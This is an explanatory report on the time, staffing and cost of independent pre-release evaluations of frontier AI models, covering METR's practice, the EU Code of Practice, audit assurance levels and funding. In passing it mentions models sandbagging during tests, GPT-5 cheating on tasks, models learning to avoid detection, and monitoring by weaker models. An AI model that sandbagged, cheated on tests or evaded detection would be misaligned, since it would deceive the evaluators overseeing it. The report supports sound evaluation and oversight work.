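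Human baselines take more time as tasks get longer. One attempt at a 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days. If three people each attempted 30 such tasks, they would work about 2,400 hours in total, more than a year for one full-time employee. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be ten times as long a year later, and a single human attempt at a task of that length would take almost seven working weeks. Evaluators can easily fall behind, as METR did when a shortage of long tasks undermined its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

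METR has dealt with this partly by estimating human times. When it revised its task set in January 2026, it had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be between about 12 and 62 hours.

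The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Limited baseline data therefore matters little when a reviewer is checking whether a new model follows the trend, but it matters much more when the reviewer has to decide whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold measured in hours.

A time horizon is normally the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That is a sensible measure for many dangers, but someone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised would want to know the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are harder to get. The detection formula suggests that an evaluator needs about 300 independent successes with no failures to support a success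 rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence.

A program can score thousands of coding attempts overnight, but open-ended tasks also need experts to read and judge each result. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers themselves had to judge the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

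## How much time experts and rules call for

Experiments can show how results change with effort, but not how long a whole review should take, so people who write rules and standards have had to choose a length themselves. Their figures range from 14 days to several years. The best known is the European Union's "at least 20 business days", or four calendar weeks.

### The European Code of Practice

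That figure comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups that drafted the Code. The chapter applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. Developers who sign it agree to assess such a model fully before putting it on the European market. The assessment must always cover four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.

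Appendix 3.4 sets out what developers must provide to testers, whether employees or outsiders. Testers must have time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their evaluations, as appropriate for the risk, the method and the method's novelty. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Signatories therefore commit to adequate time rather than to 20 days. A developer could offer less and argue that its case is unusual, and an evaluator with a new method could argue for more. Charnock and colleagues sometimes call the 20 days a requirement, which is stronger than the text.

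The wording is also vague about how much of the 20 days must include access to the model. The period covers designing the tests, which an evaluator can do before seeing the model, so a developer could count two weeks of preparation and two weeks of access as 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues, however, read the whole period as access. It is also unclear whether an evaluator who tests for three risks should get one such period or three.

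Some of the Code's other requirements could easily take longer than four weeks. Testers have to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could, and minimise the risk that the model deceives them by sandbagging. In about three weeks, METR could not rule out that o3 was sandbagging, and more time with the same access would have helped little. If the tests show an unacceptable risk, the developer has to add safeguards and restart the assessment from the step of identifying risks, which takes time beyond the 20 days.

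A developer can skip outside testing altogether in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that already counts as safe. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. A model that clearly outperforms its predecessors will rarely qualify, so this exception mostly helps developers of less capable models.

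The other exception is for a developer who looks early for a qualified outside evaluator and fails to find one. The developer may then go ahead, but must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. How often this exception applies depends on who counts as qualified. The EU's AI Office was still asking experts for their views on that in June 2026, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited them to a workshop on how independent and experienced an outside evaluator must be.

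Developers may also reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. A two-week review that builds on a longer one, like METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, could therefore be consistent with the Code if the earlier results still held. These rules don't cover the quick automated tests that developers run during training.

### What happens to a developer who gives less

The Code is voluntary, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* notes, but the AI Act is binding, so developers who don't sign the Code have to comply with the Act in some other way. The drafters state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed.

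The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, ask for access to a model, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those discussions are not enough.

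Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, one of the articles behind the Code's safety chapter.

A developer who gave an outside tester five days would not automatically have broken the law. The AI Office would have to conclude that the developer had failed in its duties under the Act, and the short review would be one piece of evidence. The developer could reply that the evaluator already had its tests, that the risk was low or that the model was close to an earlier one. The 20 days are therefore best treated as a starting point, and a developer who gave much less would need to explain why. Few of the testing periods disclosed since the Code appeared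 have been that long.

### The evaluators' standard

Outside evaluators have also written a standard, *AEF-1*. Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues (2025) drafted it for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist and dates it to 4 December 2025. AEF-1 reportedly asks for a minimum similar to the European one, but only for substantially new systems. That limit makes sense because an evaluator who has tested a closely related model already has working software and results to compare.

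AEF-1 could also help evaluators get more done in the same number of days. Charnock and colleagues report that AEF-1 recommends giving evaluators the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), training details, the developer's own test results and any known weaknesses. If developers prepared this material before access began, evaluators could avoid delays like METR's five-day wait for answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

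A voluntary minimum is useful only if evaluators will insist on it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to influence current evaluations. It describes a hypothetical evaluator who worries about not being invited back unless the report is glowing. The criticism concerns favourable findings, but the same worry could lead an evaluator to accept five days without complaint. Evaluators have one defence, which is to withhold a conclusion, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6.

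### What longer periods add, according to Charnock and colleagues

Charnock and colleagues give the most explicit argument for the four-week figure. With one to three weeks, they write, evaluators can often do no more than find obvious vulnerabilities and roughly estimate the model's abilities. They can use basic prompting, public benchmarks and other existing tools, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build a scaffold for it or repeat tests that failed. With 20 business days or more, they can do all of these and also run each test more times, which makes the results more statistically reliable.

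This is plausible for an evaluator who starts from nothing, but one who arrives prepared can do more. METR was able to reach findings well beyond the obvious on o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two or three weeks because it had already spent years building its tasks.

Charnock and colleagues also don't separate calendar time from effort. They assume that staff numbers stay the same, so doubling the period doubles the hours of expert work. A larger team working for two weeks could therefore provide some of the benefit they expect from four weeks, with elicitation as the main exception.

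Their three recommended levels of access also leave the role of time unclear. The lowest, for minor updates and low-risk models, combines black-box access with at least 20 business days. They say this level gives limited assurance partly because evaluators lack time to rerun tests or design new ones, but they also say that 20 business days make this possible. They say the middle level allows more time but give the same figure. They recommend more than 20 business days only for the highest level, which includes white-box access, because testers would use more experimental methods and have more documents to study. In effect, the levels differ mainly in how much of the model and its documentation the evaluator sees.

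Charnock and colleagues are more convincing on how time interacts with access. Evaluators who have only a few days gain little from extensive training records because they don't have time to read them. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so a developer who adds access without adding time may get little benefit. They also acknowledge that taking longer has a drawback, since the model may change so much over four weeks that the version the evaluators tested no longer resembles the one the developer releases.

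In January 2026, they wrote that no frontier developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. The four organisations that tested GPT-5.6 that summer had 26 weekdays before the general release, but only 17 before the preview.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the question of how confident an outsider can be in a review's conclusions, including whether the developer might have misled the reviewers. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with its own timescale. The last column of the table is based on how the levels differ in access and in how much they rely on the company's statements.

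| Level | Time | What auditors can establish | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Mainly the properties of a particular system | False or missing information from the company, and risks elsewhere in the company |
| AAL-2 | Months | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | Deception about matters the auditors still have to take on trust |
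| AAL-3 | Years | The company's systems and processes, with few assumptions | Well-hidden deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | That the company is not deceiving them in any way that matters | Minor deception, and faults nobody has thought to look for |

At the lowest level, auditors have to take some of the company's answers on trust, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At a higher level, an auditor would look at training records, interview staff and check how the company had used its computers. A year of black-box access would not be enough to reach that level, because it would not provide this evidence.

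Brundage and colleagues consider the whole company, including its information security and safety decisions, because a model can cause harm without being released. Its developer may use it internally to write code or do research, or thieves may steal it. An outside red team with access only to the model can't assess the company's internal use, security or safety decisions, however long it works.

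They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, while The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes it as roughly the current state of affairs. The disclosed testing periods suggest that The Decoder's description is generous. The median in 2025 and 2026 was about a week, and most of those reviews were shorter than AAL-1, the lowest level, requires.

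Nobody has yet carried out an audit at the two highest levels, so the estimate of "years" for AAL-3 is untested. Brundage and colleagues consider such audits technically and organisationally out of reach for now. They want developers and auditors to run pilots, and governments and philanthropists to pay for the missing research. An AAL-3 audit also couldn't be a condition for releasing a single model, because at the current pace, developers would release several generations of models before it was finished.

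Brundage and colleagues propose examining different things at different speeds. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing things, such as how a company makes decisions about safety, in depth. A release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would run continuously. Because a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, they also want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. A one-week review at release could then be reasonable, if the slower reviews had already taken place.

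### How the United States arrived at 30 days

A draft of the US federal order on early access to frontier models gave the government 90 days with a model before release, while AI companies asked for 14. The order of 2 June 2026 provided for up to 30 days and made the arrangement voluntary.

The American figure of 30 days is close to the European 20 business days (28 calendar days), but it is the most the government can expect, while the European figure is the least that is usually appropriate. A developer that gives the government three days is within the American limit, but in Europe it would have to explain why three days were enough. The American figure also applies only to access by the government, so it does not guarantee any time to private evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research.

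The opening positions differ enough to affect what kinds of test are possible. Fourteen days include ten working days, about enough for AISI's lightest automated tests. Thirty days leave room for expert probing and some repeats. Ninety days would have been enough for an eight-week laboratory trial with novices, like the one by Hong and colleagues, if the participants had already been recruited and trained. The government gave up the chance to run that kind of study before a release when it settled on 30 days.

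Little is publicly known about how the government has used the arrangement. In August, the administration did not publish the voluntary framework for carrying it out, so outsiders can't check when the 30 days begin, which version of the model the government gets or what happens if testing reveals a problem. The best-documented case from that summer is the limited preview of GPT-5.6, but it is unclear whether OpenAI or the government saw the preview as carrying out the order, and the published accounts don't show how long government testers spent on the model.

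### Annual audits and the White House accord

American states have mostly regulated what developers disclose. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These deadlines apply after an incident and don't give anyone time to test a model beforehand.

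Illinois has gone further and will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could still last anywhere from two weeks to ten months. At OpenAI's 2026 pace of a major release about every ten weeks, a company would release around five models between audits. Auditors could still catch a developer that repeatedly cuts its testing short if they look at how it handled each release.

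Federal policy has also moved towards audits, but does not require them. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). In December, the White House set a timetable, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

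The timetable sets a deadline for hiring auditors but not for finishing an audit. This could help the auditors, since nobody has promised results by a particular launch. But a company could also meet the deadline by signing a contract and then take as long as it liked to provide access. Companies also have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may have to agree on the scope and length of the work without knowing what the auditors will need to check.

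### Reviews that don't depend on a release

METR has tried reviewing developers at intervals instead of testing each model shortly before its launch. It carried out one exercise from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. These lasted at most two and three months respectively, so both could have given METR far more time than the week or two it has usually had before a release.

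Separating the review from the launch removes the main reason for hurrying. If a checkpoint is faulty, the reviewers can repeat the work without delaying a product. The developer also has time to arrange deeper access, and the reviewers can examine models used only inside the company. Such reviews suit questions that require deep access to the developer's internal systems, such as whether a model has learned to avoid detection.

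The weakness of periodic reviews is that developers can release new models between them. OpenAI released both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 between METR's two exercises. If a new model is much more capable than the last, a review that ended in March provides little evidence about it, and millions of people may be using the model before the next review begins. Developers who rely on periodic reviews would still need a short test at each release to check that the model is within the limits of the last full review, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

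Embedding evaluators at a developer would close the gap by making the review continuous. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had endorsed the idea, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The conditions include full editorial control for evaluators, several evaluation organisations at each company and openness about the access evaluators get. They concern independence and openness more than duration, which matters less when evaluators stay.

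Even an evaluator who spends six months at a company might get only a few weeks of useful testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the parties agree on access rights in advance, because a developer might otherwise restrict access during a review or prevent evaluators from following up a worrying result. It also warns that vetting staff and escorting them around the premises can slow the work.

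### Measurement and negotiation

The table lists the proposed periods by what they regulate. Several can't be compared directly because some set a minimum length, others a maximum length or a frequency.

| Rule or proposal | Period | What the figure regulates | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 20 business days | Usual minimum for most tests | Drafting by expert working groups |
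| Charnock and colleagues | 20 business days, or more with white-box access | Recommended minimum | The Code, earlier papers and expert discussions |
| Brundage and colleagues | Weeks to years, then continuous | Time for each level of assurance | Expert judgement and practice in other industries |
| US order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Maximum for voluntary government access | A compromise between 90 and 14 |
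| Illinois | Every year from 2028 | Frequency of audits | State law |
| White House accord | By 31 December 2026 | Date for hiring auditors | Voluntary commitments |

None of these figures comes from an experiment on how many faults testers find in different lengths of time. The Code gives no calculation for its 20 business days. It uses the same number as its example of how long a public call for evaluators should stay open, which has little in common with testing a model. This suggests that the drafters chose 20 days because it is about a working month and therefore convenient.

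The agreement on about four weeks is also weaker evidence than it looks. Charnock and colleagues took their figure from the Code, so it isn't independent support for the Code's figure. Several of the documents also involve the same experts. Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel helped to lead the Code's working groups and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their co-authors include Conrad Stosz, George Balston and Charles Foster, who worked on AEF-1, and Aidan Homewood and Stephen Casper, who wrote the paper on access with Charnock. They know the field well, but their agreement is closer to one informed opinion than to several separate ones. Many of them also work for organisations that would benefit from longer access, just as the companies that asked for 14 days would benefit from shorter access.

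Practical experience gives some support to a figure of this size. AISI's lightest set of tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. In a four-week review, that would leave two or three weeks for elicitation, expert probing and repeats, enough to allow for the delay from a faulty checkpoint or a five-day wait for answers. But this reasoning doesn't show that 20 business days is better than 15 or 30. It also assumes that the tests already exist, and it leaves out studies that take months regardless of the rules.

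Developers and evaluators could measure the benefit of extra time with fairly little effort. When a review lasts a month or more, they could publish the date testers found each serious fault. If most findings came in the first week and almost none in the fourth, a longer review with the same methods would probably add little. OpenAI could do this for GPT-5.6, which four organisations tested for more than a month.

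Two teams working separately on the same model could also estimate how many faults both had missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it also found about half of all the faults, the total is about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations this way. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number of missed faults would probably be higher. Even a low estimate would give a regulator a better basis than any current rule for judging whether four weeks had been enough.

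## What a review costs in money, staff and compute

Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of each of their four assurance levels. An AAL-1 engagement, the minimum they recommend for any frontier AI, would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. They say these figures carry "very high uncertainty". Nobody has carried out an audit at the two highest levels, so those estimates can't be checked against actual costs.

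A company that releases models often may not save money by choosing the lower levels. A developer with five releases a year would pay $1.5 million to $3 million for an AAL-1 engagement on each. A single AAL-2 audit of the whole company could cost less, although each release would still need a short check.

### METR's budget and staff

METR is an American tax-exempt organisation and has to file a public return, which offers a way to check these estimates. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries, and took in $13.6 million. Donations made up 99.7% of its income, and it earned nothing from selling services. Its year-end reserves would have covered about eight months of spending.

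The return also lists the pay of eleven employees. Including benefits and pay from related organisations, the median was about $236,000.

METR has grown since then. Its website lists about two dozen technical staff and seven operations staff, besides leadership and policy staff. At the 2024 median, the technical and operations staff alone would cost over $7 million a year, compared with a total salary bill of $4.1 million in 2024. METR told donors in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that each of its three main programmes could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. This request suggests that METR wanted to spend nearly twice as much in 2026 as in 2024, though it was not a budget.

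Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, describes hiring excellent researchers and engineers as the main constraint on its size. Fundraising limits hiring to some degree, because METR wants people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, where pay has risen steeply. METR warns that it lacks the capacity to measure every notable model. Its list of time horizons leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for example.

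### Why budget divided by models misleads

METR published three evaluation reports in 2024, on GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dividing its spending by three gives $2.7 million per report, about five to nine times the estimate for AAL-1.

That figure overstates the cost of a review because it also covers a lot of METR's other work. From March to June 2026, METR published only one predeployment evaluation, of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), it also published a risk report on four companies, several research notes, a survey and a free platform for running evaluations.

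The apparent cost per review also depends on what counts as a review. In the autumn of 2025, METR carried out a full predeployment assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and lighter capability tests of four other models. Counting all five as reviews, instead of only the full assessment, would cut the apparent cost per review by 80% for the same spending.

In other ways, the calculation understates the cost. METR's accounts don't show what its free tokens would have cost, or the hours a developer's staff spend answering its questions. A review also uses tasks and human baselines that METR paid for in earlier years. The same problems apply to a calculation for AISI, which tests models before release but also studies their safeguards and their effects on society.

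A cost estimate based only on a review's testing period can leave out weeks of work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window of about 20 business days, from 16 February to 16 March. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, and one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the company's monitoring. The report came out on 19 May, nine weeks after the window closed.

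### A budget for 20 business days

Estimating a review's budget part by part avoids these problems but requires many assumptions. The budget below is for one model over the 20 business days in the European Code of Practice. It covers a set of ordinary software tasks, 30 long tasks, a search for rare misbehaviour, and probing by outside experts.

| Item | Quantity | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
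| Evaluator's staff | 6 people for 20 days | $1,600 a day | $192,000 |
| Domain experts | 4 people for 10 eight-hour days | $150 an hour | $48,000 |
| Human baselines | 30 tasks, 3 people each, 27 hours | $50 an hour | $121,500 |
| Model use | 132 billion tokens | $2 per million | $265,000 |
| Computers for the tests | 5,886 runs of 2 hours | $2 an hour | $23,500 |
| Security | 10 staff days and equipment | $1,600 a day, plus $10,000 | $26,000 |
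| Write-up and developer's checks | 2 people for 10 days | $1,600 a day | $32,000 |
| Total | | | $708,000 |

The staff rate is based on METR's median pay in 2024, which was $236,000. That comes to about $1,070 a day over 220 working days, or about $1,600 after adding half for overheads. Six people is the size of the team METR has placed at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

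The budget uses a rate of $150 an hour for domain experts, which METR assumed for skilled human work in a study of AI research costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-4's outside testers mostly received about $100 an hour in 2022. The baseline rate comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, in which Lee (2026) reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. The true cost is probably higher, because $50 is the minimum and the people METR hires have about five years' experience on average. The number of experts, the cost of the test computers, and the allowances for security and writing are assumptions.

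The security item would be larger for an evaluator that had to set up its procedures from nothing. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy also limits staffing in a way the table doesn't show, because a manager can't simply move a colleague from another project to help when a review falls behind.

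#### Runs, tokens and prices

The token figure covers two passes through METR's 228 tasks, at an average of 10 million tokens per run. METR runs each task six times, so one pass takes 1,368 runs (METR's own round figure for an evaluation is about 1,000) and two passes use about 27 billion tokens. The budget includes a second pass because, in practice, METR's software breaks or a task needs fixing. METR can in theory finish a pass in about a day, but with these problems and the human review of suspicious runs, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

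Five attempts at each of the 30 long tasks add 75 billion, and 3,000 runs to look for rare misbehaviour add 30 billion.

The price comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and compares AI models. In July 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens for text that Claude Opus 5 read and $25 per million for text that it wrote. A model working on a long task reads its own earlier work again at each step, and Anthropic gives a 90% discount on text it has already stored for this purpose. Storing the text in the first place costs 25% extra. If 90% of the tokens are stored text, 5% are new text to read and 5% are output, a million tokens cost

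0.90 × $0.50 + 0.05 × $6.25 + 0.05 × $25 = $2.01.

This price depends on the mix of tokens. With 98% stored text and 1% each of new text and output, a million tokens would cost about $0.80. Without the discount for stored text, the original mix would cost $6 per million tokens, and the token bill would rise from $265,000 to almost $800,000. Test software that doesn't use the discount could therefore raise the cost of the whole review by about 75%.

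At $2 per million tokens, an ordinary run costs $20. Artificial Analysis measured similar costs on a set of knowledge-work tasks, where Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task at its highest effort setting and Claude Fable 5 cost $22.30. The most capable models can cost more. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos might cost five times as much per token as Opus, but that it needed fewer tokens to solve the same problem. If Mythos used as many tokens as Opus, this review would cost about $1.8 million.

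#### How far to trust the total

Tokens are the largest single item, at 37% of the total, but human labor makes up 58%. If the developer supplies the tokens and the baselines already exist, the cost falls to about $322,000, near the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' range for AAL-1. Their estimate is therefore plausible under those conditions. The agreement is not strong evidence, however, because both figures depend on guesses about staffing. Doubling the team to 12 people would add $192,000.

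The budget also leaves out the work of writing the tests and any study of how much a model helps human participants. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took about 22,600 participant hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, that time alone would cost about $450,000, more than half the table's total.

An evaluator can save money by repeating only part of the developer's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that a full repeat takes substantial time and computing power. More often, outsiders reproduce only results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a danger threshold. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it relies on the developer's tests having identified the right risks.

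### What happens as tasks get longer

The cost of a human baseline rises in proportion to the length of the task. The cost of model use rises faster, because the number of tokens slightly more than triples each time the length doubles, by AISI's rough figures. The table applies this rule to the 30 long tasks and leaves the rest of the budget unchanged.

| Length of the long tasks | Human baselines | Tokens for the long tasks | Everything else | Total |
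|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $36,000 | $19,000 | $436,000 | $491,000 |
| 27 hours | $121,500 | $150,000 | $436,000 | $708,000 |
| 160 hours | $720,000 | $3 million | $436,000 | $4.2 million |

With 8-hour tasks, salaries and fees are the main expense, and the baselines cost more than the tokens for the same tasks. Tokens become more expensive than baselines when tasks reach about 20 hours if the programmers earn $50 an hour, or about 100 hours if they earn $150. With 160-hour tasks, tokens for these 30 tasks make up over 70% of the budget.

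The estimate in the last row may be much too high. It assumes 10 billion tokens, or $20,000, for each attempt, twice the most that METR allowed per run when it had models work on an open-ended research problem. If 5% of those tokens were output, a model writing 100 tokens a second would need 58 days to produce that output. Yet METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Real attempts at very long tasks will probably use fewer tokens than the rule predicts, unless many copies of the model work at once.

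The baseline figures are more certain, but an evaluator can reuse baselines across models. Spread over ten models, the $121,500 for 27-hour tasks comes to about $12,000 per review. The evaluator has to pay for new tokens for every model. Reusing baselines saves money only as long as the tasks remain hard enough, and *Progress Report December* (2026) describes even METR's enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

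Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Lee points out that a single 160-hour baseline would cost at least $8,000 and that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make time for it. The work would take each programmer four full weeks, so an evaluator who started it on the first day of a 20-day review would not get the results until the last day.

Leaving out the long tasks makes estimates less precise. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker, who works at METR, told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When one task matters that much, a few more baselines at several thousand dollars each are good value.

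### Compared with training a model

Even an expensive review costs very little compared with the model it examines. Suppose a frontier model takes 10^27 arithmetic operations to train, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 a second in practice. Training would then take about 700 million chip-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost about $1.4 billion, excluding salaries, failed experiments and data.

The $708,000 review would add 0.05% to that, and the version with 160-hour tasks would add 0.3%. These percentages depend on a guess about the cost of the training run, but even if training cost only $100 million, the $708,000 review would add less than 1%.

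Delay probably costs the developer more than the review itself. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 million a day, holding it back for the 28 calendar days of the review could cost up to $28 million, about 40 times the review's price. The developer might recover some of those sales later, but could also lose customers to a competitor. This helps explain why evaluators can get large numbers of free tokens but only a week to use them. Starting a review earlier could therefore save a developer far more than making it cheaper.

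For a non-profit, the price matters much more. The $708,000 is almost 9% of everything METR spent in 2024.

### Who pays

METR accepts no payment for evaluations. Its money comes from philanthropic foundations, individual donors, AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but according to METR's *Why donate?* it can no longer accept any gift made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

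This protects METR from losing income when it criticises a developer. But METR still depends on developers for access and tokens, and Barnes lists free model access as a conflicting incentive. METR published nine evaluation reports in 2025. If each had used $265,000 worth of tokens, the total would have been $2.4 million, more than a quarter of METR's spending in 2024, though most of the reviews probably used less. A developer that withdrew free access could still force METR to test less, and METR couldn't get access to an unreleased model anywhere else.

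A reviewer that refuses payment may still not be free to publish all its evidence. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

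Developers may also provide support in kind. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but the operational part is harder for any embedded team to meet, and this one uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace as well as its models.

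Donations also don't rise with the number of models. If developers release twice as many models, a donor-funded evaluator has to raise more money, skip some or do less on each one. An evaluator that charges developers can hire more people as the work grows. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs but refuses any payment that depends on the result.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that such a rule is enough, because an evaluator may still expect a favourable report to bring more work, or at least continued access. They note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they want the field to make progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. The White House accord gives companies the same deadline for hiring auditors, so the first of these contracts will probably use the existing payment model.

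Other industries also limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Only six companies are due to hire auditors under the accord. An audit firm that worked only for these six, at equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each and break both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other clients. A firm with many other clients could meet the limit easily, but it might have less expertise in the most capable models.

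Developers sometimes hire outsiders just to add testing capacity. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a normal use of outside assessors during periods of intensive testing. This can improve the developer's own testing, but an outsider who runs the developer's tests on the developer's schedule provides little independent assurance. The same organisation could both add capacity and do independent assessments for one company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend strict boundaries between the two kinds of work.

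A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, and AISI also funds work at METR. Public funding makes an evaluator depend on a government's priorities instead of a company's. It also links evaluators that may look separate. AISI and METR use different methods, but when both test a model and agree, AISI has helped to fund both results.

A common fund could let developers pay for reviews without choosing the evaluators. Developers would pay a fee for each release, and an independent body would select and pay the evaluators. Reviewing five releases a year from each of six companies, at $708,000 each, would cost about $21 million, roughly two and a half times what METR spent in 2024. The companies could easily afford this, but finding enough qualified people would be harder. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

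### Whether automation lowers the cost

Automation makes parts of a review much cheaper. If a person needs 15 minutes to read the record of one run, reading all 1,368 runs from METR's task set would take 43 working days and cost about $68,000. A model can screen them for far less, and METR's reviewers then check only the runs that the model or a keyword search has flagged.

Evaluators seem to have used much of this saving to do more. METR had AI review GPT-5's reasoning, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Few evaluators could have paid people to read that much text, so automation added a check rather than reducing an existing cost. METR's staff and spending plans have also grown as its tools have improved, but METR took on new kinds of work over the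 same period, so its budget doesn't clearly show how it used the saving.

Shared software can save evaluators from paying for the same engineering twice. METR released Hawk, its platform for running many tests in the cloud, for use by others, including at least one government unit. METR is also studying how much weaker, and so cheaper, a monitoring model can be than the model it monitors.

Falling prices help less with the tests themselves, because an evaluator can choose a cheap model to read the transcripts but has to run the tests on the model under review. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge-work tasks, Claude Opus 5 at high effort beat Fable 5 for less than half the cost per task, but that doesn't make Fable 5 cheaper to test.

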